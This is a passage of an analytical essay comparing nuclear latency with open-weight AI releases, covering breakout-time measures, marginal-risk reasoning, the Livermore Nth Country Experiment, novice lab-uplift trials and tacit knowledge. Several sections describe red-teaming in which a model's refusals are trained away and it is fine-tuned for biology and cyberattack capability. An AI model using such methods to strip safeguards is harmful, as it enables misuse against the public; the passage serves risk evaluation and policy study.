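# Open-weight AI releases and nuclear latency: what happens when a dangerous capability cannot be recalled

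## What nuclear latency means and what publishing model weights does

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technical ability to build a nuclear weapon but has not built one. Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons. About 30 have at some time had the plants needed to produce bomb material, and most of those never built a weapon. Some never wanted one, while others stopped under pressure or chose to keep the option for later. Scholars usually express latency as the time a state would need to build a weapon, which ranges from many years for a state that starts with nothing to a few months or less for one that has nearly everything in place.

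Publishing AI models raises a similar problem. Some companies keep their models on their own servers and sell access, so they can monitor customers and cut them off. Others publish the model as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. If such an open-weight model could help somebody attack a computer network or make a biological weapon, everyone with a copy holds part of a dangerous capability, including the great majority who will never use it that way. Nobody can recall the copies. The harm is latent in roughly the nuclear sense, because an actor could cause it after some preparation but has not prepared.

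Governments have spent decades managing latent nuclear powers with export controls, inspections, security guarantees and, occasionally, sabotage and bombing. Some of that experience may apply to published models, but few published works have examined whether it does. *Hedging Our Bets* (Whitlark and Mehta, 2019) suggests that the study of latency might help with other technologies that have both civilian and military uses, but the two it names are drones and cyber platforms. The comparison with open weights therefore has to start from the definitions.

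### Latency, hedging and breakout time

A nuclear bomb needs a core of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes a specialised plant. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment, typically in gas centrifuges, raises that share, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Civilian reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent and weapons about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both, according to the online journal Global Security Review. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel.

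Whitlark and Mehta call a state latent if it has a working enrichment or reprocessing capability and has not used it to acquire weapons. They count 32 states that have ever had the capability. Ten of these have or once had nuclear weapons, another 17 had a weapons programme at some point, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had one. They also find in a statistical analysis that alliances, lasting rivalries and economic capacity drive states towards the technology, while energy needs generally do not. Latency can be legal, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its non-nuclear members to acquire nuclear weapons but lets them build enrichment and reprocessing plants. Some governments have used the mere ability to build weapons as a deterrent against attack, a strategy that *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*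 examines.

But a state can have the plant without wanting the option of a weapon. In *Never Say Never Again*, Levite asked why the dozens of nuclear-armed states forecast in the 1960s never appeared. Part of the answer was hedging, in which a state deliberately keeps the option of a weapon open without building one. Levite placed hedging between nuclear pursuit and nuclear rollback, and gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged governments to hold back. In *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, Levite (2019) later blamed the forecasters as well, because analysts had read a wish for the bomb into nuclear activity that often had other motives.

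*Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026) defines its terms more narrowly than most work does. It uses latency only for the unintended build-up of relevant capabilities. A state that deliberately holds back is hedging, and a state that could have a device within roughly three to six months of deciding to build it has reached the "threshold". Levite and Dalton acknowledge that other scholars often use latency and hedging interchangeably. A comparison with AI needs the wider sense, in which latency means the capability whatever the motive, because a developer who publishes a model learns almost nothing about the motives of the people who download it.

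Analysts usually measure how close a state is to a bomb by its breakout time, which runs from a decision to build until the state has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants and accounts for their material, puts that amount at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Analysts like the measure because material is the hardest ingredient to get and the easiest to count. Levite and Dalton warn that it can mislead badly. A usable weapon also takes a working warhead, a means of delivery, a military organisation able to handle it and a policy for the whole effort, and a state may be far ahead on one of these and far behind on another. Estimates also depend on the end point chosen. Outside observers often say that Japan could build nuclear weapons in six months to a year. An internal Japanese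 government study reportedly estimated three to five years, because its end point was a miniaturised warhead that would fit on a missile.

### Which states count as latent

In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons if they had the required material. Sagan's *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* traces how others repeated the remark without the condition about material. By 2005 Greenpeace was saying that 35 to 40 countries could build atomic weapons in several months.

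Political scientists had made much the same mistake in their data. Stephen Meyer's 1984 index scored states on general industrial and scientific indicators, some of them rough proxies. A state that had run a research reactor for three years was assumed to have nuclear engineers, and one that made cars, radios and televisions was assumed to have specialists in explosives and electronics. Meyer found 34 latent states in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the index, assumed that any state could buy uranium on the open market, and found 48 in 1992. A later version by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke ranked Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea for 2001, although North Korea had already separated plutonium and was five years from its first nuclear test. South Africa had built six bombs, dismantled them and kept hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, but it fell short of full capability on the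 same index because it was coded as lacking chemical engineers and nitric acid.

Sagan argued that these indices measure self-sufficiency, meaning whether a state could eventually build a bomb without outside help. No state ever has, since even the American and Soviet programmes drew on foreign scientists and, in the Soviet case, on spies. Latency ought to mean how quickly a state could build a bomb from its current position, which depends first on access to bomb material.

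Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015), in *Almost nuclear*, built a dataset on this principle, covering 241 enrichment and reprocessing plants from 1939 to 2012. By this measure, 31 countries developed the capacity to build a bomb, and 10 of those went on to acquire arsenals. But one laboratory-scale plant is enough to qualify, so Yugoslavia, which could produce only small amounts of plutonium, counts as latent alongside Japan with its commercial plants. The measure still identifies the states that could build a bomb soon better than car factories do.

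The choice of measure matters for policy. If 48 states could already build a bomb unaided, controls on the supply of nuclear technology had largely failed, and tightening them would achieve little. Jacques Hymans drew roughly that conclusion from Stoll's figures. If the scarce item is an enrichment or reprocessing plant, far fewer states have one and the controls still protect something. With AI, one can likewise count everybody who holds a capable model file, or only those who also have the computing hardware, skill, materials and access to a target needed to do harm with it.

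In *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents*, Ford (2024), a former US nonproliferation official, describes latency as a continuum with no sharp cut-off. Ford also considers it ubiquitous, because almost any reasonably sophisticated country could build a bomb if it wanted to. Nobody can erase the know-how, so some latency will always exist, and Ford calls true irreversibility in disarmament an illusion. (Hands-on skill may not last as well as written knowledge.) Ford still wants governments to restrict the tools and means as far as they can, but argues that the main job is now the political task of influencing what states decide to do with a capability that outsiders can no longer reliably deny them. This approach depends on dealing with a modest number of governments, each with interests to bargain over, whereas an open-weight release also reaches people whom no diplomat could identify.

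### What happens when a developer publishes the weights

The weights of an AI model are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts step by step until the model performs well on its training data. The finished weights hold what the model has learned, and running the model means doing arithmetic on a user's input with them. Training is the expensive part, and someone who downloads the finished weights doesn't pay for it. Meta's Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours of processor time to train, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) puts the cost at around $6 million at the cloud rates of early 2024.

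Kapoor and colleagues define an open model as one whose weights are widely available, even if the developer keeps the training data and code private. For latency, the important differences from a hosted model are that the developer cannot recall the model or see how people use it. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so a provider who notices abuse can refuse the request or close the account. The developer of a published model can ask download sites to remove the file, but existing copies still work and their owners can share them directly. Licences that rule out certain users or uses are easy to ignore. The refusals and filters that developers build in also offer little protection, because users can undo them through fine-tuning, further training that changes how a finished model behaves.

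The contrast is not absolute. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, which can weaken the restrictions on those models too. Many people run open models through specialised hosting companies, which know what models their customers use and could help monitor those customers. Many people who can download a large model lack the hardware or expertise to do much with it.

### Marginal risk

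An irreversible release is not necessarily harmful. Kapoor and colleagues propose judging releases by their marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do with other tools, such as a web search or a hosted model. An assessor first names the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have, and then establishes how large the risk and how good the defences were without open models. Next, the assessor examines the evidence on what open models add. Finally, the assessor considers how easily defenders could adapt and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

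Kapoor and colleagues also assessed two cases and reached opposite conclusions. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and no evidence had surfaced of criminals succeeding with open ones. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because open image models let people with no special skill produce such pictures of specific victims, many of the models ran on a laptop or a phone, and good defences were hard to find. These judgments, especially the first, were about the models of early 2024, and Kapoor and colleagues expected them to change as capabilities and defences changed.

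The framework's stated limits are that it does not weigh risks against the benefits of openness, such as wider research and more competition, and that it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of. Assessors also compare a model with the alternatives available on the day of release, but the file stays in circulation permanently, while hardware gets cheaper and users find new ways to adapt it. If they compare each release only with the one before, they may miss a large total increase in risk that builds up in small steps.

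### Time to capability

Nuclear analysts have long estimated latency by listing the tasks that remain and working out which can overlap. Sagan describes a pioneering 1977 attempt by a team under Albert Wohlstetter. The team estimated that nine states with full access to bomb material could build a first weapon in one year if they carried out the remaining steps in parallel. Fifteen states with a reactor but no separated material would need four years, the time it takes to build a reprocessing plant, with weapon work going on at the same time. All other states would need at least six years. Sagan points out that the team never explained how a state in the middle group could turn plutonium into metal before the plant that was to supply the plutonium had opened. A 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues used a much more detailed timeline of 196 tasks. It estimated that six weapons would take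 about six and a half years at a normal pace and just under five in a crash programme.

The same arithmetic works for an actor who needs an AI model for some harmful purpose, although neither Wohlstetter nor Harney had software in mind. Tasks done in sequence add up. Tasks done in parallel take as long as the slowest of them. Let M be the time needed to build the model, P the time for work that can go on alongside, and S the time for work that must come afterwards. Time to capability, T, is then:

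T = max(M, P) + S

Publishing the weights sets M close to zero and leaves the other terms where they were.

Two hypothetical actors show how the same release can save different amounts of time; the figures are not estimates of any real case. The first needs 24 months to build a model and 18 months to acquire laboratory skill, and can do both at once. Publication cuts the total from 24 months to 18, saving six months. The second needs 24 months to build the model and then one month of preparation, so publication cuts the total from 25 months to one, saving 24. If the first actor's laboratory training took 30 months, publication would save no time, because the training would take longer than building the model.

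So the effect of publishing a model depends heavily on the complements. After a release, a harm that needs only a computer and a short preparation is much closer than one that needs a laboratory. The formula takes the 24 months as given, but the right figure depends on the actor, and so does the marginal risk, measured here as time saved. Most individuals could never train a capable model, and for them publication turns "never" into 18 months or one month. Somebody who can already get the same help from a hosted model has a short M to begin with and gains little.

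A more serious problem is that the formula treats its terms as independent. A capable model might help its user with the laboratory work and so shorten P as well, whereas an enrichment plant does not help its owners design a warhead. Experiments are needed to show how much models do this. Sagan's caution about nuclear timelines applies at least as strongly here. States that start from the same technical level take different lengths of time to build a weapon because their urgency, competence and internal politics differ, and estimates based on American experience tend to obscure this.

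### The missing step

Many people who know both fields doubt that the comparison is very useful. Klyman and Piliero (2024) make the standard objection in *AI and the A-bomb*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They argue that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing plutonium, so nonproliferation policy can concentrate on those two steps. They argue that AI has no such step because "no narrow capability or 'mode' separates peaceful and harmful AI systems." The system that helps chemists find new drugs could help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and software that writes business emails in bulk can also write disinformation.

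Nuclear technology does not divide cleanly into civilian and military uses. About 40 per cent of the plants in the latency dataset served exclusively civilian purposes, including reprocessing plants, and a centrifuge that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material. Levite and Dalton find only a few activities that point fairly clearly to a weapon, such as enriching uranium beyond 20 per cent or casting it as metal, and no treaty bans even these outright. But every route to a bomb runs through a small number of large, specialised plants, where inspectors can measure the enrichment level and weigh the product.

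The objection is weaker in this form, but it still holds. Klyman and Piliero note that AI also has a bottleneck before release, since training an advanced model takes scarce chips, as a bomb takes scarce material. After release, anyone who has the file no longer faces that bottleneck. The weights contain no equivalent of the 25 kilograms of uranium that an inspector could look for to tell a dangerous holder from a harmless one. Any remaining separable step must be among the complements, unless developers create one by removing the dangerous knowledge before they publish. The cases cover both possibilities. The history of the centrifuge shows how long controls on a separable step can last, and recent experiments with filtered training data show whether a developer can build such a step into a model.

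## Two tests of what outsiders can do: the Nth Country Experiment and OpenAI's gpt-oss study

How much time a publication saves depends on how far public material takes someone who has little else. People inside a weapons laboratory or an AI company are badly placed to judge this, because they already know the answers. Two such organisations have used stand-ins for outsiders instead. In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked young physicists to design a bomb from published sources. In 2025, before publishing one of its models, OpenAI trained a version of it for harm to find out what a malicious user could do with the file. The two studies address the same question and share several blind spots, although OpenAI's researchers did not present their work as a successor to Livermore's.

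### The Nth Country Experiment

After France tested its first bomb in 1960 and became the fourth nuclear power, American analysts began to write about the "Nth country problem", the possibility that an unknown number of other states might follow. Livermore started the Nth Country Experiment in the spring of 1964, shortly before China became the fifth nuclear power. The fullest public account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), a Washington research institute that obtains and publishes declassified documents.

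The laboratory picked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. Their task was to design a nuclear explosive with a "militarily significant" yield, meaning that a few such weapons would change a small country's foreign relations. They could read anything unclassified and ask for calculations and experiments, which Livermore staff carried out using only openly published techniques.

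*Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) describes how the laboratory kept its knowledge from influencing the result. The physicists communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, because a committee member's expression might have revealed that they were on the right track. The staff answered the physicists' questions but volunteered nothing. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the project's reports, compared his colleagues to a New Englander who confirms that a road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the driver is heading the wrong way.

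The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in December 1966. Livermore staged a hypothetical test in April 1967. According to Dobson, Frank later told the physicists that their device would have produced an explosion of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb's. The device was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck.

The project lasted three years, but much of the work was part-time. Dobson and colleagues put the total effort at about three person-years. Almost half of that went into the final report and other paperwork, so the design took less than two person-years. A government in a hurry might have needed even less. The physicists admitted they could have finished a simpler type of bomb much sooner, and chose the harder type partly because it was a more appealing problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that the rulers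 of an Nth country might care more about quick results.

Other features of the experiment made success easier than it would be for most outsiders. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not, because these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The three also had a weapons laboratory's computers and support staff. And unlike the Manhattan Project's scientists, they knew from the start that a bomb could work.

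The experiment's largest limit was that its ground rules left out the production of nuclear material, as well as engineering and fabrication. Frank called producing the material the first major technical problem facing an Nth country and designing the weapon the second. Nobody built the device, so the experiment could not show how many faults a real workshop would have introduced. An appendix to the project's summary report put the cost of a reactor and associated processing plants to make the material at about $60 million, with another $10 million a year to run them, including the salaries of several hundred people.

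Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes from the experiment that the limiting factor was access to bomb material, not know-how. That is probably right, but the experiment could not have shown it, because it assumed the material was available. The cost estimate and the time each task takes are better evidence. A country can design a bomb while it builds the plants, and Wohlstetter's team allowed four years for a reprocessing plant alone. A country that began both on the same day would have had its blueprint about a year before its plutonium, so keeping the design secret would not have delayed it. Secrecy would matter much more against a group that had stolen or bought its material. Selden worried about this case after the attacks of September 2001, and thought a bomb "certainly possible" for terrorists with enough technical skill and resources.

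### What OpenAI did to its own model

OpenAI released two open-weight models, together called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Developers of earlier open models had usually estimated possible harm by measuring how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that this tests only the version the developer releases, whereas a determined attacker will change it. They therefore fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks.

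The team imagined an adversary who has expertise in machine learning, can collect specialised training data and has a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but cannot train a model of this quality from scratch. They first trained the model further so that it refused almost no unsafe requests but kept most of its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it on specialist material and gave it practice using a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

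Wallace and colleagues judged the results against OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model counts as "High" in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. OpenAI had placed o3, the hosted model used for comparison, below that level, but had treated ChatGPT Agent, another hosted system, as High since July 2025. The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese developers.

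| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against other open models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-to-find practical knowledge (multiple choice) | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
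| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four outside tests by SecureBio, on average | About level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

SecureBio is a non-profit that works to reduce biological risks. The fine-tuned model scored higher than human experts on the long-answer questions but well below them at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The released version scored zero on the long-answer questions because it refused to answer them.

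The cyber results were weaker. On professional-level competition puzzles, fine-tuning produced a small gain within the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. No model, including o3, broke into any of five simulated computer networks without hints, though Wallace and colleagues expected that a security professional could. Most failures came from running slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches, rather than from gaps in security knowledge.

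These results come from the models of mid-2025, and the cyber results have become outdated especially quickly. James Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that by the spring of 2026 Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from general release because of its cyber capabilities.

### The case for release

There were two main arguments for publishing gpt-oss. Even the fine-tuned model performed below o3 overall, and o3 was itself below High. Other open models also already scored at or near the fine-tuned model's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what the best models could do, and they report that this contributed to OpenAI's decision.

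The two sets of comparisons probably err in opposite directions. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open models for harm, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from those models and overestimated the difference gpt-oss would make. Correcting for this strengthens the case for release. In the biology comparison with o3, they used an internal version that does not refuse, as an upper bound on what an attacker could extract from the public one by trickery. Actual users still have to get past o3's refusals and OpenAI's monitoring, so an unrestricted copy of gpt-oss could add more to an attacker's options than the similar scores suggest.

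OpenAI may not have found the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Because they had far more skill and computing power than most attackers, their estimate is reasonable for 2025, but it may not hold for later years.

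### Small steps that add up

The more serious difficulty is the choice of baseline. The marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues starts from the risk that exists without open models. Comparing gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1 measures only what changes when one more developer publishes, given what others have already published, so the baseline rises with every release.

A hypothetical case shows the effect. Suppose a test scores dangerous capability from 0 to 100, everyone agrees that a model above 80 should stay unpublished, and the best open model scores c₀ = 60. Each developer publishes only if the new model adds no more than d = 4 points to the best one available. After n releases the score can reach

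cₙ = c₀ + nd

so the fifth release brings it to 80 and the sixth to 84. All six passed the marginal test. Steps of this size would also be hard to see, since some of the tests in the gpt-oss study had margins of error several points wide. Six developers in a row could honestly report no clear increase over the model before.

Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open releases could reach High or beyond "even without any clear step change improvements". They expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

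The baseline has risen since. Zhang cites estimates that open models trail the best hosted ones by six months to a year. By those estimates, open models as capable as ChatGPT Agent would have appeared by about the summer of 2026. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test that fits this, in which a researcher asked several models a harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist, gave 85 per cent to each of the reports from two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and 75 per cent to the one from Anthropic's hosted Claude Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 refused to answer. The test had only one question and one grader, and the open models got their best marks at a higher effort setting than Claude used. At the "high" setting, Kimi K3 also scored 75. Still, a developer who compared a new release with these models would be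 starting from a much higher baseline than OpenAI did in 2025.

Defenders of the marginal test reply that holding back one model does not remove the others. If DeepSeek's model is already on thousands of computers, an attacker who cannot get gpt-oss will use DeepSeek's model instead. This is correct for a single developer making a single decision. But every developer can justify a release by pointing to the others' releases, and together they bring about an increase in dangerous capability that none of them would have chosen in one step.

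Another reply is to add a fixed ceiling. Wallace and colleagues recommend weighing absolute risk alongside marginal risk, and OpenAI's High threshold can serve as a limit that stays put when competitors publish. This solves the arithmetic problem for one company, but not for the field unless other developers adopt a similar ceiling. It also requires tests good enough to detect when a model has reached it.

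Gradual increases at least give defenders time. Six steps over two years are less dangerous than one jump of the same size if someone uses the two years to patch software or improve the screening of synthetic DNA orders. A marginal test encourages complacency because each assessment shows little change.

The scores may also matter less than they seem to. A model could gain 20 points on questions about laboratory work and still be of little use to someone doing that work. The 2026 trials of novices are directly relevant here.

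### Novices in a real laboratory

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The questions test mostly explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy. Laboratory work also needs tacit knowledge, such as the ability to tell by eye whether cells are healthy, which people can learn only through practice and personal contact. Frank had made a similar point in the Livermore briefings, recalling that after the Second World War many people believed the secret of the bomb would fit on a few pieces of paper, while most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

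*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of whether models help with practical laboratory work. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best hosted models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus.

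Access to the models made no clear difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with access completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A larger share of the model users succeeded at growing cells (69 per cent, against 55 per cent of the other group) and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

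The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the headline suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of participants to finish without models and 40 per cent with them, but so few finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the workflow into separate tasks, so completing it did not show that someone could carry out a whole project alone. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, and cite the gpt-oss study on that point.

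Models helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. They recruited a small sample of ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 with a scientific background and programming experience. But the contrast with Active Site's result seems to support the view that a lack of hands-on skill holds beginners back.

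Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, cast doubt on this. With colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection before assembling them. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials had asked for the correct pieces, but only 12 produced the right result, which suggested that poor laboratory technique was the problem. The notebooks showed that many had requested the correct pieces among several others and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded.

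That figure may overstate the hands-on skills of beginners in general, since those who chose correctly were probably the more able ones. But it does show that bad advice from the models explains part of the poor result, and developers can fix bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes and handled badly written questions better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also writing for SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

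The trial used hosted models, but it is also informative about open ones, because a hosted model with its filters off is close to what a user has after downloading a model and removing its restrictions. With a lag of six months to a year, open models would have matched the trial's models during the first eight months of 2026. A fair first guess is therefore that such an open model gives a beginner a modest benefit, perhaps 1.4 times and probably not above 2.6. That guess is likely to be too low for the better open models available by the end of the year.

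The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit. The forecasts for Active Site's own trial give some reason for caution, because they put completion at 12 per cent without models and 27 per cent with them, well above the actual rates in both groups.

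### Who the outsider is supposed to be

Each of these studies measured what one kind of person or attacker could do. James Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague, and proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. Medical researchers similarly register the plan of a trial before collecting data. Specifying the attacker in advance would prevent anyone from picking a convenient one after seeing the results.

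The list shows how narrow a range the studies above cover. Livermore's physicists were exceptionally able, knew nothing about weapons, and had three years and a national laboratory's computers. OpenAI assumed an attacker with plenty of money and machine-learning skill, but it tested only a model answering questions and solving puzzles, with no human attacker or laboratory. Active Site's participants were beginners with eight weeks and a fully equipped laboratory. None of these resembles a small group with one trained biologist, modest funds and two years to work.

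Such a group may benefit more than beginners, because a trained person can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that AI agents can now run some biological design tools largely by themselves, which opens those tools to more people and lets experts try far more designs. A trial limited to novices would not measure the gain to experts.

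The studies also leave out much of what a real attempt would involve. An attacker has to obtain materials without attracting attention, set up a workspace, and get through many failures without colleagues to ask for help. Leaving out these difficulties makes the tested capability look more dangerous than it is, although testing only the techniques of a given year makes it look less dangerous.

A success in such a test also proves more than a failure. Livermore's physicists succeeded, which showed conclusively that able people could design a credible bomb from public information. OpenAI's team failed to bring gpt-oss up to the level of the company's best hosted models, which shows only that one skilled team did not manage it with the methods of 2025. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian members of parliament in February 2026 that existing tests can show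 an AI system to be dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that its new hosted model, Claude Opus 4.6, would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic could still respond if evidence of misuse appeared, whereas the developer of an open model has to judge the risk before release.

This is also why testing before release is much more useful than testing afterwards. When Livermore began its experiment, the relevant physics had been in libraries for years, so the government could learn from the result but could no longer change the situation. (It classified the new design, but not the fact that the physicists had succeeded.) OpenAI ran its tests while it could still decide not to release the weights.

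### Who decides

OpenAI built the model, designed the tests, chose the comparisons and made the decision itself. SecureBio ran some of the biology tests and METR was among the outside groups that gave feedback, but the study describes no outside body whose approval OpenAI needed. OpenAI published its methods and the warning against its own argument, which is more than many developers have done.

In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should publish an advanced model's weights. One company can judge a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with minimal evaluation. They cite Meta as an example of weak practice because it released its most advanced models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. The European Union's voluntary code of practice, finished in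 July 2025, advises developers of both open and hosted models to take safety measures before release and acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor afterwards. Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable US rules specifically on open-weight models at that time.

A year later, government policy had changed less than the models had. Zhang writes that government involvement still consists largely of requiring companies to disclose how they manage risks. American and British government bodies have recognised that restricting the release of weights is among the strongest measures available, but Zhang finds no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

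Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a developer may open a model further as it produces credible evidence that the risks are under control. This would replace the moving baseline with a fixed one, since each model would have to meet the standard of its tier whatever competitors had already published. But Krueger doubts that tests can provide this kind of evidence, so regulators would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The system would also have to cover nearly every developer able to train such a model, in China as well as in Europe and the United States, because a single release outside it would make the capability available to everyone and give the next developer a precedent to cite.

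## Whether dangerous knowledge fades: bomb designers, South Africa's dismantled arsenal and copied model files

Nobody can withdraw a published model, but it could become less dangerous if people lost the knowledge needed to use it. In the 1990s, two sociologists of science argued that building nuclear weapons takes skills that are not recorded in any library, and that these skills could die with the people who have them. They were responding to the usual view that nobody can uninvent the bomb because its principles are in every physics library.

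### Why a bomb might be forgotten

MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) starts from the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge lasts as long as somebody keeps a written copy, but tacit knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, disappears if one generation stops practising and the next never learns.

MacKenzie (1996) reprints the full argument in *Knowing Machines*. If designing and manufacturing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, a long enough break (MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest two generations) could leave a country with the drawings and documents but nobody able to build from them. The country could still get the bomb back, but it would have to reinvent much of it, which might be no easier than inventing it the first time.

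The first evidence comes from Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first bombs. Robert Oppenheimer, its future director, wrote in May 1942 that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. Three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the unexpected work was in engineering and manufacturing, which the physicists had assumed would be simple.

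MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers relied on very large computer programs, but said even the best left out important physics. They counted a prediction as good if the actual yield was within 25 per cent of it. Knowing when to trust the program took judgment. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One designer had tried to put everything they knew into a classified textbook and failed. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

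Such a small group could disappear through retirement alone. Suppose a laboratory has 50 designers spread evenly between the ages of 35 and 65, everyone retires at 65, and it hires nobody. After 15 years, 25 designers remain, and after 30 years, none do. If a newcomer needs ten years beside an experienced designer, the laboratory has to start hiring again by year 20, when about 17 are left. Anyone hired later can learn only part of the craft before the last designer retires.

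Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the need for judgment was an argument against one, so they had a motive to stress their own judgment. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this but point out that the minority who favoured a ban did not deny the role of judgment, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had more reason to defend the programs.

### Copying a bomb from its plans

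Later weapons programmes are a more independent test. The Soviet Union received a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who spied for it, and took four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain took five years, although it had Fuchs himself and more than twenty other scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. British planners in 1944 had expected a staff of under 400 for all their atomic research, but by 1952 there were more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on the weapon. Pakistan reportedly received a tested design from China. One American official compared the design to a recipe, which does not guarantee a good cake at the first attempt, and Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

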